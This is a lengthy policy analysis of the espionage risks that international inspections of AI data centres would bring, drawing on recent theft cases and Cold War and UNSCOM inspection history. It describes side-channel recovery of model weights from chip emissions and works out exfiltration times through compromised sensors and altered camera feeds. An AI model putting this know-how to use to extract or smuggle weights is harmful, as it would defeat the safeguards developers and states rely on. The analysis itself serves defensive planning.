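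In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted the weights of a small neural network from a chip's emissions. They placed a probe close to the exposed silicon of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. The network had two layers, each with 32 small filters. By comparing the measured emissions with those expected from different possible weights, they worked out which values the chip was using. Earlier attacks on graphics chips had targeted their general-purpose circuits, but this one worked on the specialized circuits that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI.

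They also detected emissions from an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, as it ran a language model. The signal was still measurable from 100 centimetres away, through glass. In this exploratory part of the work, they examined whether a distant listener could learn details such as how much text the model had produced, and traces of the weights. Other research has had different targets. *Energon* (2025) is about identifying transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, from a chip's power and heat, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about recovering users' prompts and the model's answers from small devices.

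None of this shows that a spy could read a leading model from across a data hall. Horvath and colleagues did not test data-centre chips, and the network they attacked had a tiny fraction as many weights as a leading model. Thousands of neighbouring chips would also add noise. But *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes today's AI hardware as probably poorly defended against such attacks, and notes that secret chip designs make the problem hard for outsiders to study. The shortage of published attacks on a host's machines is therefore weak evidence that they are secure.

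Inspections could also remove some of the obstacles to such an attack. A spy outside the building struggles to get close and may have little time to listen, but an agreement could allow the inspecting party's sensor to sit next to the chip for months. Horvath and colleagues' attack also assumed that the attacker knew what data the network was processing. An inspecting party that ran its own safety test would know this because it would have written the questions. A host that approved the sensor and the test separately could miss the danger of allowing both at once.

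The danger depends heavily on how often the sensor takes a reading. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that a thousand power readings a second can leak data from a chip even when it runs in its sealed mode. They consider this infeasible with totals over longer periods, though totals can still show how much computing took place and sometimes what kind. Baker and colleagues want fine measurements because readings from individual chips leave less room to hide forbidden work than readings from a whole building. Inspectors would therefore often have an honest reason to ask for the more revealing data.

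For military sites, the time of a reading can also be sensitive. If several sensors record the same loud noise or electrical pulse, an analyst can estimate the sensors' locations by comparing when it reached each one. Harack and colleagues raise this risk for hardware whose location a state wants to hide.

### From 17 minutes to 2,700 years

One obvious precaution is to limit how much data each instrument can send. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, or weights, and each takes up one byte. A thief with a connection that carries one gigabyte a second could copy the whole one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes.

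Now suppose that data can leave only through a thousand sensors, each of which may send one kilobyte a day, for a total of one megabyte a day. A thief who controlled all of them and used their whole allowance would need about 2,700 years to send out the model, but could send a ten-kilobyte training recipe, which is a few pages of text, a hundred times on the first day.

| What the thief takes | Size | Over one fast link | Through a thousand limited sensors |
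|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1 terabyte | 17 minutes | 2,700 years |
| The model compressed to half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 1,400 years |
| The changes made by fine-tuning | 100 megabytes | a tenth of a second | 100 days |
| A training recipe | 10 kilobytes | almost instantly | less than a day |

Even if a thief compressed the model to half its size, getting it out would still take more than a thousand years. A fine-tuned model could be much easier to steal. As Horvath and colleagues note, a developer may start from a publicly available model and change only a small part of it, so a thief who downloads the public version needs to steal only the changes. At the size assumed here, getting those out would take just over three months.

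The limit would also have to cover every device, because restricting data from power meters would achieve little if live video could flow freely. A good video feed can use about one megabyte a second, so a thousand cameras streaming to the inspecting party would together match the fast link. If the cameras were altered to hide stolen data in one percent of their feeds, they could send the whole model in about 28 hours, though something else inside the building would have to supply them with the weights.

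Limits on data volume protect weights far better than ideas. An instrument that obtained the recipe could send it out within even a small data allowance, though some instruments, such as a power meter, never come into contact with a developer's code.

Much tighter limits would help somewhat. Harack and colleagues suggest that an assessor working in a sealed facility could send out a single bit (yes or no) for each judgement. Sending the ten-kilobyte recipe that way would take 80,000 judgements. But some valuable secrets fit in one bit, such as whether an abandoned training method works after all. The host therefore has to protect ideas mostly by keeping people and devices away from them.

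### Data requests

Sensitive information is hardest to protect when the inspecting party asks for records, because the host has to select the sensitive material and hand it over or submit it to a secure site. The records are also often small, so limiting their volume would make little difference.

A single chip inventory would help a rival estimate the host's computing power. Repeated inventories would also show how quickly the host can replace failed chips. For a Chinese host, serial numbers might expose suppliers who had evaded American export controls.

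Training records reveal more. In one of Baker and colleagues' schemes, the host labels each job as training or inference and declares which memory locations or data packets contain the weights, the training data and the users' data. These declarations would save an honest checker a lot of searching, but they would also help a thief find the same material. Developers might also have to provide a second version of their training code, rearranged so that it is easier to check, and a competitor would find that version easier to learn from.

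The inspecting party may need to examine only a few records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a host has falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. But the host can't know which records the inspecting party will choose, so it must keep them all for as long as it wants to prove its compliance.

Storing prompts and training data for inspection creates an archive that might not otherwise exist. Some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data kept. Baker and colleagues warn that the stored data could include medical records or classified intelligence, and that storing it creates a risk of leaks even if the inspecting party never looks at it. They estimate that storage would cost around 0.01 percent as much as running the model, so companies would have little financial reason to delete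 anything. They suggest keeping data for only a few days where possible, or only a small sample. A short period would reduce the harm from a theft, but it would give the inspecting party less time to notice that something was wrong and ask for more data.

Summary reports avoid most of these problems, but a rival can learn a lot by combining them. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a government declares a national total of 1,000,000 chips and lists 880,000 of them at civilian sites. Anyone can subtract to find 120,000 chips unaccounted for, even though the government has said nothing about secret work. If the gap grows to 150,000 in the next report, the rival learns that a secret programme may be expanding, and roughly how fast. Harack and colleagues see a similar problem with letting states exempt a few sensitive sites or jobs from inspection, because a rival could get some idea of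 how much computing goes to the military from the number and size of the exemptions.

The timing of changes can be just as informative. If monthly reports show a developer's training work falling sharply while its inference work rises, a competitor might guess that the developer has finished a large model and is testing it before release. Because this pattern appears only across several reports, a host that checked each report for secrets before sending it could approve every one and still reveal its launch schedule.

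A promise of confidentiality would not prevent this. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would oblige the inspecting agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns. This duty is useful against an official who passes on a stolen document, but it is much harder to apply to an analyst who works out a secret from reports the host supplied willingly, since nobody may notice.

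The most awkward disclosures may come from honest hosts whose declared work doesn't seem to account for all their chips. Baker and colleagues note that the share of an AI chip's capacity in use can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, so the inspecting party may have to assume a level of efficiency when it checks the declared work against the number of chips. A developer that is less efficient than assumed will seem to have chips doing undeclared work, and may have to prove that its engineers are less capable than its rivals thought. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting party could help such a developer improve, but acknowledge that this would transfer technology to a competitor.

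Monitoring power use could also reveal that a developer trains models more efficiently than assumed. Baker and colleagues expect that a new method which makes training more efficient could change the pattern of power use. They want inspectors to look for such changes because a cheat could use the time saved for forbidden work. The inspecting party would then know that the developer had found something new before asking about it. The developer could clear itself by explaining the method, but it would remain under suspicion if it kept the method secret.

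## How much would inspections add to the spying that already happens?

A host that refuses inspectors can still lose secrets. Employees copy files, hackers break in, and competitors hire away researchers or study the finished product. The harm from an inspection is therefore limited to what a rival would not otherwise have learned, or would have learned only later. Estimating that harm requires some idea of how much already leaks, but most of the public evidence comes from people who got caught.

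### Four recent cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. They covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

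In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions still stand. In September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, and Ding is appealing against the convictions.

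The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This suggests that Google's defences were weak at the time, because an engineer without much of a plan still took thousands of pages. The arrest came in March 2024, almost two years after the first upload.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with governments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer over the device on 9 October, and the case has not reached a verdict. OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed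 or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

The engineer is charged with illegal recording, not espionage. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him or her to an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for flights out of the country for the engineer's family. Prosecutors have not said what the recordings were for, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). The defence says the family had planned to spend parental leave in Saudi Arabia and that the official is a relative by marriage. The engineer pleaded not guilty in November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

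Also in October, the security start-up Cathedral announced that, in a research demonstration, its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Cathedral said that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, and said that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

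The allegations about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, are the least settled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after press reports of extramarital affairs. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence suspects one of the women of being a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). Nvidia's board ordered an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that any secrets had been compromised. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) that evidence of an attempted intelligence operation is not evidence of stolen technology.

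Of the four cases, only Ding's includes a proved theft of AI secrets, and none is known to involve stolen weights. This is weak evidence that no one has stolen weights, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave nothing for a prosecutor to find. The think tank IAPS points out that state-sponsored Chinese hackers have stayed inside critical American networks undetected for months or even years. Most AI companies also had no duty to report a breach when IAPS wrote its report. OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

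All four targets are American, which probably reflects what American courts and journalists can see. American intelligence agencies have obvious reasons to be interested in Chinese developers too, but a Chinese host would have even less public evidence for estimating its own losses.

### Rivals under one roof

Some American and Chinese companies already keep their servers in the same buildings, where they share power, cooling and network connections. This is called colocation. Shah and Feldman report that more than 90 percent of the world's public data centres work this way, and that they hold roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. An American developer could be training a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant that is subject to China's intelligence laws. Landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are, and developers short of space, especially in Southeast Asia, accept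 whatever is available.

Flaws in the software that separates customers or manages the building can also expose the tenants' machines to each other. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have made companies keep model weights on servers separate from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe the rule as effectively dead.

Tenants already have some of the access that people worry about giving inspectors, with less supervision. They can send technicians when they like, bring in their own equipment and stay for years. A government that tolerates this has a weak case for refusing an escorted visit to the same hall. Shah and Feldman describe this opportunity for spying but give no example of a theft carried out this way. A developer with a building to itself isn't exposed to other tenants, so inspectors would bring a new risk there.

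### Copying without breaking in

A rival can also learn a lot by using a model as a customer. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

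Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. This makes stealing a released model's weights somewhat less valuable, because a rival can get part of the benefit more cheaply. Distillation reveals little about how the developer trained the original or what hardware it used. It also works only on models that the rival can query, which excludes a stronger model that the developer keeps for internal use. Inspectors might come near such a model if they visited the cluster running it.

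Hiring a rival's researchers exposes methods that distillation misses. A researcher who changes employers remembers which experiments worked and, often more usefully, which ones failed. A contract can forbid the researcher to pass on secrets, but a former employer can seldom prove that an idea came from its own laboratory. Both criminal cases above involved job offers. Ding had one from a Chinese start-up, and the OpenAI engineer allegedly had repeated approaches from Saudi Arabia. Hiring either of them would have been useful to the new employer even without any theft.

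Developers also give some secrets away. They choose which methods to publish and when, but every competitor can use a method once it is published. Many leading Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so inspections add no risk of theft for those weights. These developers would still want to protect their unreleased models, training data, unpublished methods, and the number and origin of their chips. An American company that keeps its weights private has more to lose from the theft of a model.

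These legal routes reveal little about guard routines, alarm systems or secret government work. To learn about those, a rival has to recruit someone, break in or watch from outside. It would therefore learn more from an inspection that exposed them than from one that exposed an idea already circulating among researchers.

### What today's defences can stop

The best-known scale for a developer's defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues wrote for the American research organisation RAND. Each of its five levels corresponds to the kind of attacker that the defences should stop:

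| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

For the fifth level, Nevo and colleagues had in mind an operation with about a thousand people, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. They thought a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to withstand one. The scale was designed for protecting model weights, so a developer could score well on it even if spies were recording its researchers' conversations about their best ideas.

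Thiergart's group is aiming for Level 5, which the industry is far from reaching. IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to be secure against advanced states. No security standard existed specifically for such buildings, so IAPS proposed writing one in stages, starting with current best practice. It urged governments to hurry because adding protection to a finished building costs more. It also expected companies to spend too little on security, because part of the harm from a theft falls on their country and their competitors.

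A rival's inspector may have the training and equipment of a state intelligence service, as at Levels 4 and 5, and some of the physical access that makes an employee dangerous at Level 3, so no single level fits well. Defences that would catch someone like Ding might not catch a trained officer who had spent months preparing for one visit.

### The case that inspectors would add little

Inspectors would be few, and the host would know their names. It could research their backgrounds before they arrived, search their equipment, clear rooms before they entered and escort them throughout the visit. Ding faced none of these restrictions. He had a company login, years of legitimate access and colleagues with no reason to watch him.

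Inspectors would spend far less time at a developer's sites than its staff do. Suppose a dozen inspectors each visit for ten days a year, and 3,000 employees and contractors each work there for 220. The inspectors would spend 120 person-days on site and the staff 660,000. A rival that recruited one of those employees would get 220 days of access a year, mostly without an escort, and that person could read internal documents. For an intelligence service that wants training methods, recruiting an employee looks much more worthwhile than briefing an inspector.

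This comparison is strong for visits to count chips or check cables, but it weakens as inspectors ask for more access. An inspector who examines training code or interviews researchers may learn things in a week that an ordinary employee would never have permission to see. Counting person-days also assumes that a technician is as useful to a spy as a researcher is. Finally, the comparison leaves out instruments, which stay in the facility after a ten-day inspection ends.

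### The case that they would add a lot

Inspectors would enter a data centre legally, and a treaty could oblige the host to keep letting them in, whereas a spy who enters under a false name risks prison and may get only one chance. The host would also find it harder to respond to suspicious behaviour by an inspector. A company can dismiss a contractor the same afternoon it becomes suspicious, but expelling an inspector may look like an attempt to hide a violation, and the other state may expel one in return. The host might therefore tolerate conduct that it would never accept from its own staff.

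Inspections can also make earlier thefts more valuable by helping a rival check what it stole. Stolen information is often old or incomplete, and the host may have planted some of it. Suppose a rival has a stolen, two-year-old plan of a cluster and can't tell whether the host built it. An inspector who came to count chips could find out in an afternoon, without seeing anything the host considered especially sensitive. Similarly, training records could show whether a developer had adopted a method the rival had stolen. The rival could then put its engineers and chips to work on that method with much less risk of wasting them.

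A rival that is unsure which of the secrets it has stolen are true could gain more from a little reliable confirmation than from stealing another thousand pages. No public data show how confident the United States or China is in the secrets it has stolen, and their intelligence services would be unlikely to say.

An inspection could also reach places where existing spying has had little success. A commercial developer may employ thousands of people from many countries, but a government hall in the same data centre may admit only a few dozen people with security clearances. Comparing inspectors with the developer's whole workforce would therefore badly understate how much inspections could add to spying on the government hall.

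### How better security changes the comparison

Let *b* be the chance that a rival steals a particular secret in a given year without inspections, and *i* the chance that it gets the secret through an inspection. If the two are independent, the total risk is *b* + (1 − *b*)*i*. Inspections add only (1 − *b*)*i*, because they make no difference to a secret the rival has already stolen.

The table uses invented figures to compare a badly protected host with two better protected ones.

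| Host | Risk without inspections | Risk through an inspection | Added risk | Inspections' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security | 50% | 2% | 1 percentage point | 2% |
| Strong security, inspections no safer | 5% | 2% | 1.9 percentage points | 28% |
| Strong security, inspections half as risky | 5% | 1% | 0.95 percentage points | 16% |

When the host improves its security in the second row, inspections' share of the total risk rises from a fiftieth to more than a quarter. The risk they add nearly doubles, even though the inspectors behave the same way, because the host would now probably have kept its secret without inspections. The better protected host is still far safer overall, with a total risk of about 7 percent compared with 51 percent.

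The third row is more realistic if the improvements also restrict visitors. Limits on the data that can leave a building protect against an altered instrument as well as a hacker, and a rule that nobody handles a server alone applies to inspectors too. Other improvements, such as stricter vetting of employees, would do nothing about an inspector the rival government chose.

The formula treats a secret as either safe or lost, so it omits the value of confirming information a rival already has. It also assumes that inspections and ordinary spying succeed independently, although an inspector can use a stolen plan to decide where to look. It still helps explain why a security service might become less willing to admit inspectors as its country's defences improve. A developer that is losing secrets through its own staff can reasonably regard a few escorted visitors as a minor problem. One that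 had spent billions to reach Level 5 would see them as one of the few remaining ways in, and would want to plan the inspectors' access when designing the building.

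## Who was allowed to inspect, and when did inspectors spy?

A host that fears spies among its inspectors will want a say in who comes. Past agreements have given hosts anything from an almost unlimited veto to no say at all. The later conduct of some inspectors shows how much protection vetting can offer.

### Lists, objections and immunity

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear forces. Under the US Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, each country gave the other a list of up to 400 inspectors, who made short visits, and another of up to 300 monitors, who continuously watched particular facilities. Everyone listed had to be a citizen of the country that submitted the list. The lists gave each person's full name, date and place of birth and, if available, passport number.

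A country could reject an inspector only if that person was under indictment there, or if it had convicted or expelled them. It could reject any monitor it found unacceptable. The difference makes sense because a monitor might spend months near a factory and get to know its workers, while an inspector would leave within days.

Each side could change its lists only once every 21 days and could add no more than 30 inspectors at a time, so replacing all 400 would have taken fourteen changes and about nine months. These limits gave the host's security service time to research each newcomer. For most inspections, the host also learned the team members' names at least 16 hours before they landed, although the inspectors could wait until after they arrived to name the site they wanted to see.

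Inspectors had the same protection from arrest and prosecution as diplomats, and the host could not read their papers. Only their own government could waive this immunity. If the host decided that someone had broken the inspection rules, it could notify the other side, which then had to recall that person and remove their name from the list. A spy would normally face nothing worse than being sent home. At an AI developer's offices, the protection for papers would let an inspector leave with notes on training methods.

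Hosts have more freedom to reject inspectors from international inspectorates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it sends a state the name, nationality and qualifications of each proposed inspector, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also withdraw its acceptance later. It doesn't have to give a reason, and the agency then has to propose someone else.

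Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list of proposed inspectors. The state can still reject an inspector later, but once it has notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team for that inspection.

| Who is inspecting | When the host can refuse a person | What limits the refusals |
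|---|---|---|
| START inspectors | After an indictment, conviction or expulsion | The short list of permitted grounds |
| START monitors | Whenever it finds the person unacceptable | The other side can do the same |
| IAEA inspectors | At any time, for any reason | The agency's board can take up repeated refusals that impede inspections |
| Chemical weapons inspectors | At any time, for any reason | No removals after notice of an inspection |

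With an inspector's name and date of birth, a security service can search its files for an earlier embassy posting, an expulsion by an ally or a career that doesn't fit the person's supposed expertise. AI specialists would be easier than most to check, since many have published papers and worked for well-known companies. But the search will miss people without a record, such as a new recruit or an honest engineer who has no link to any intelligence service until an officer asks to talk after the trip.

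### Known intelligence officers as inspectors

American and Soviet negotiators did not try to bar everyone with an intelligence background from the inspection teams. The US On-Site Inspection Agency began work in early 1988 to carry out the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had been an army attaché in Moscow and had commanded the US Military Liaison Mission in Germany, according to Harahan's official history of the agency, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. Scott Ritter, a junior Marine officer who joined the agency that year, recalled in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart* that the mission's real job was to spy on Soviet forces in East Germany. Several other veterans of the mission also joined the agency.

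Soviet officials almost certainly knew this. In August 1988 Lajoie led a team to a secret missile test site at Kapustin Yar, where several inspectors took shelter from a sudden rainstorm inside a missile canister. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie remarked that if he had come within 100 miles of the site as an attaché four years earlier, he would have been in a very difficult situation.

Each side could list 200 approved inspectors. The American teams included analysts from various government agencies, and Lajoie's agency briefed them on the way in and debriefed them on the way out, at air bases in West Germany and Japan. So even an inspector who did nothing improper reported everything of interest to a government with large intelligence services. When rivals inspect each other, the host can use vetting to learn who the inspectors are, but it should assume that whatever it shows them will reach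 the other side's analysts.

#### What the FBI and the inspection agency did

The FBI director chose Edward Curran as the On-Site Inspection Agency's first deputy director for counterintelligence. According to Ritter, the FBI took charge of counterintelligence operations involving Soviet inspectors in the United States, and the inspection agency worked alongside it.

Soviet inspectors had fewer privileges than diplomats, Lajoie said. American officials routinely searched their luggage and technical equipment, and escorts stayed with them throughout each inspection. Thirty inspectors lived near the Hercules rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, and a similar number of Americans accompanied them. Before the inspectors arrived, the plant trained all its employees and senior managers in the treaty's terms and security precautions, according to a chapter of the official history on the Federation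 of American Scientists website. An AI developer could easily give its staff similar training. An engineer who knows what inspectors may ask is less likely to explain too much out of politeness.

The agency also worried that its own inspectors living in a closed Soviet city might be recruited by Soviet intelligence. A recruited inspector could overlook violations as well as betray secrets. Ritter was told to leave the short-visit teams alone, because their trips gave the Soviets little chance to compromise anyone. He instead drew up a plan for the resident inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory, which included random lie-detector tests and three extra counterintelligence posts.

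The Secretary of Defense approved the plan, but Colonel Douglas Englund, who helped run the Votkinsk operation, thought it was lunacy. As Ritter tells it, Lajoie settled the argument by agreeing to take one lie-detector test himself and then quietly shutting the programme down. The three officers went to Votkinsk, but under Englund's command. Ritter, who took part in these events, published his account thirty years later in a tribute to Englund, and it misdates the first inspections by a year. The official history confirms Curran's post, but the lie-detector story depends on Ritter's account.

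Many of the inspectors at Votkinsk were contractors rather than government employees. A subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft, an American defence company, supplied up to 23 of the 30. A government checking AI facilities might also have to hire specialists from industry, since few officials could assess a training run.

It is unclear from these accounts whether Soviet inspectors stole secrets at Magna or Soviet intelligence recruited anyone at Votkinsk. A government that catches an inspector spying may prefer to send the person home quietly, and one whose spy succeeds will say nothing. Both governments kept the arrangement for thirteen years, so they presumably thought the risk was worth taking. But the resident teams had little to steal, because they stayed outside the factories and examined vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile or its largest stage. Their experience is a reasonable guide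 to the risk from inspectors who count chips at a data centre's gate, but a poor guide to the risk from inspectors who read training code.

### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had a much more hostile host. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq had not negotiated the terms and had no right to refuse individual inspectors.

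Most of UNSCOM's staff were on loan from governments, which continued to pay them. Ewen Buchanan, who became a spokesman, says in Krasno's *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office to find someone for a vacancy, and a colleague working there mentioned it to him. Borrowing staff quickly gave UNSCOM people who understood missiles or nerve agents, and the UN had few of its own. But an inspector's pay and next job depended on a government that wanted to know about Iraq.

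Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM from 1997 to 1999, said in an interview (Scoblic 1999, *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*) that he knew members of his staff had leaked reports and assessments to the governments that sent them. He said he was referring to countries other than the United States, and he called the leaking a low level of malfeasance. He also had no doubt that officials from states that later complained of American spying had fully briefed their own governments on what they learned at UNSCOM.

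UNSCOM had good reason to want governments' help, because Iraq lied to it constantly. Butler described aerial photographs of about a hundred heavy military trucks in the desert, which had left a suspected weapons site as inspectors approached. When UNSCOM asked, Iraqi officials denied there had been any trucks. Security Council resolutions called on states to assist UNSCOM, and about forty did. An American U-2 spy plane took photographs for UNSCOM.

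#### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM approved

In 1995 Ritter, by then an UNSCOM inspector, suggested listening to the radios of the Iraqi units that hid weapons. The fullest account of what followed is a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, who relied largely on American and UN officials, most of them unnamed. *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, a mailing list post by Klevnas, reproduces the article.

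Rolf Ekeus, Butler's predecessor, approved the idea in 1996. Inspectors carried commercial scanners and recorders into Iraq, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The results came too late to help inspectors during a search, but they showed how Iraq warned its weapons sites and moved material out of the way.

The units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for hidden weapons would also hear about his security. Ekeus said he had warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997. Washington was trying to bring Saddam down, so information about his security was potentially more valuable to it than the information UNSCOM had asked for.

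In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent intercepted messages by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. American officials said they had wanted to protect inspectors, whom Iraq might have harmed if it found the scanners. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get sole control of the information.

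Whatever the motive, UNSCOM could no longer check what the Americans were doing. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA sent partial ones, and only to Butler and his American deputy. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest. Some UNSCOM officials grew so suspicious that the Americans invited them to NSA headquarters to look at the raw material. Such a visit could reassure them about the messages they saw, but not about what the NSA had done with its copies.

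#### The hidden antennas

On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post reported a second operation. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to unnamed American officials cited by the newspaper, the technicians also hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, noted that, unlike in the radio operation, UNSCOM reportedly knew nothing about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with its search for banned weapons.

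If the report is accurate, this is the closest precedent for a rigged sensor in a data centre. The cameras had a legitimate purpose, the host knew where they were, and the organisation running the inspection was also a victim. Vetting the technicians would have done little good, because those who knew about the spying worked for the government that had supplied them. Protection would have required examining the equipment.

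#### Admissions and denials

Official accounts changed within days in January 1999. On the 6th, a spokesman for UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that the UN had no evidence, only rumours (United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999)). Asked that evening whether UNSCOM had helped spies, Butler said "Absolutely not!" (RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999)). By the 7th, American officials were confirming the radio operation, after denying that they had used UNSCOM's intelligence for American purposes. By the 9th, Butler had conceded that information his team gathered might have gone secretly to the United States, but he denied any part in it (Riley's *Now Butler Admits UN May Have Fed Iraqi Secrets to US* (1999)).

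American officials argued that UNSCOM had asked for the help and that any extra intelligence was a bonus. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* adds that officials blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its weapons and its leader. They also told the Post that the extra material was of little use against Saddam. Other reports at the time suggested that it had helped choose targets for American and British air strikes in December 1998. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used towards regime change, but would not discuss whether Washington had hidden the antennas from UNSCOM.

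Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing about the antennas. Butler told Scoblic there was a credible argument that someone had added an extra circuit to equipment supplied to UNSCOM, but that he could not know what people had done behind his back. He also said he had turned down some proposals for intelligence help and had used less of it than Ekeus.

The most serious allegation, that inspectors helped to plan a coup, is also the least well supported. Ritter wrote that nine CIA officers were on an inspection team in Iraq during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have organized it. The New York Times, which saw his book before publication, noted that he did not offer proof of all his claims. Coe and Vaynman accept that the CIA penetrated inspection teams, and they cite reports that it used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam. It is fair to conclude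 that the United States obtained intelligence through UNSCOM beyond what UNSCOM needed, because American officials said so, but the coup allegation remains unproved.

#### How Iraq closed its doors

Iraq had for years accused inspectors of spying. In late 1997 it ordered the Americans on UNSCOM's staff to leave, and in January 1998 it blocked a team led by Ritter, whom it called a spy. It banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. UNSCOM withdrew its people just before the December air strikes, and none of them went back.

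The newspaper reports appeared after this breakdown, so they did not cause it, but they made it much harder to repair. An Iraqi ambassador said the accusations proved that "Iraq's grievances were justified", as The Irish Times reported in *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term, and in December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new organisation. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

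Iraq's complaints about spies were partly true, but they were also convenient, since Iraq had weapons secrets to protect in the early 1990s and a leader to protect throughout the inspections. This combination did the most damage because governments that opposed the inspections could point to a real abuse, and governments that supported them could no longer promise Iraq that inspectors would look only for weapons.

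### Staffing rules for the next inspectors

The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. Its chairman, Hans Blix, had previously run the IAEA. His organizational plan, published by the United Nations (2000), seems designed to correct UNSCOM's flaws.

Most UNMOVIC staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Outside experts could join inspection teams only after UNMOVIC had trained them and given them UN contracts. UNMOVIC would accept experts paid by their governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. Staff would learn the sites and dates of inspections only if they needed to know.

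A single office would receive intelligence from governments, and its head would share sensitive material only with Blix and people Blix named. Intelligence was to flow only from governments to UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC staff could ask a government to clarify a report or tell it what kind of information would help, but they could not offer inspectors' findings in return. Rice (2000), in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, traced this rule to the allegations about UNSCOM.

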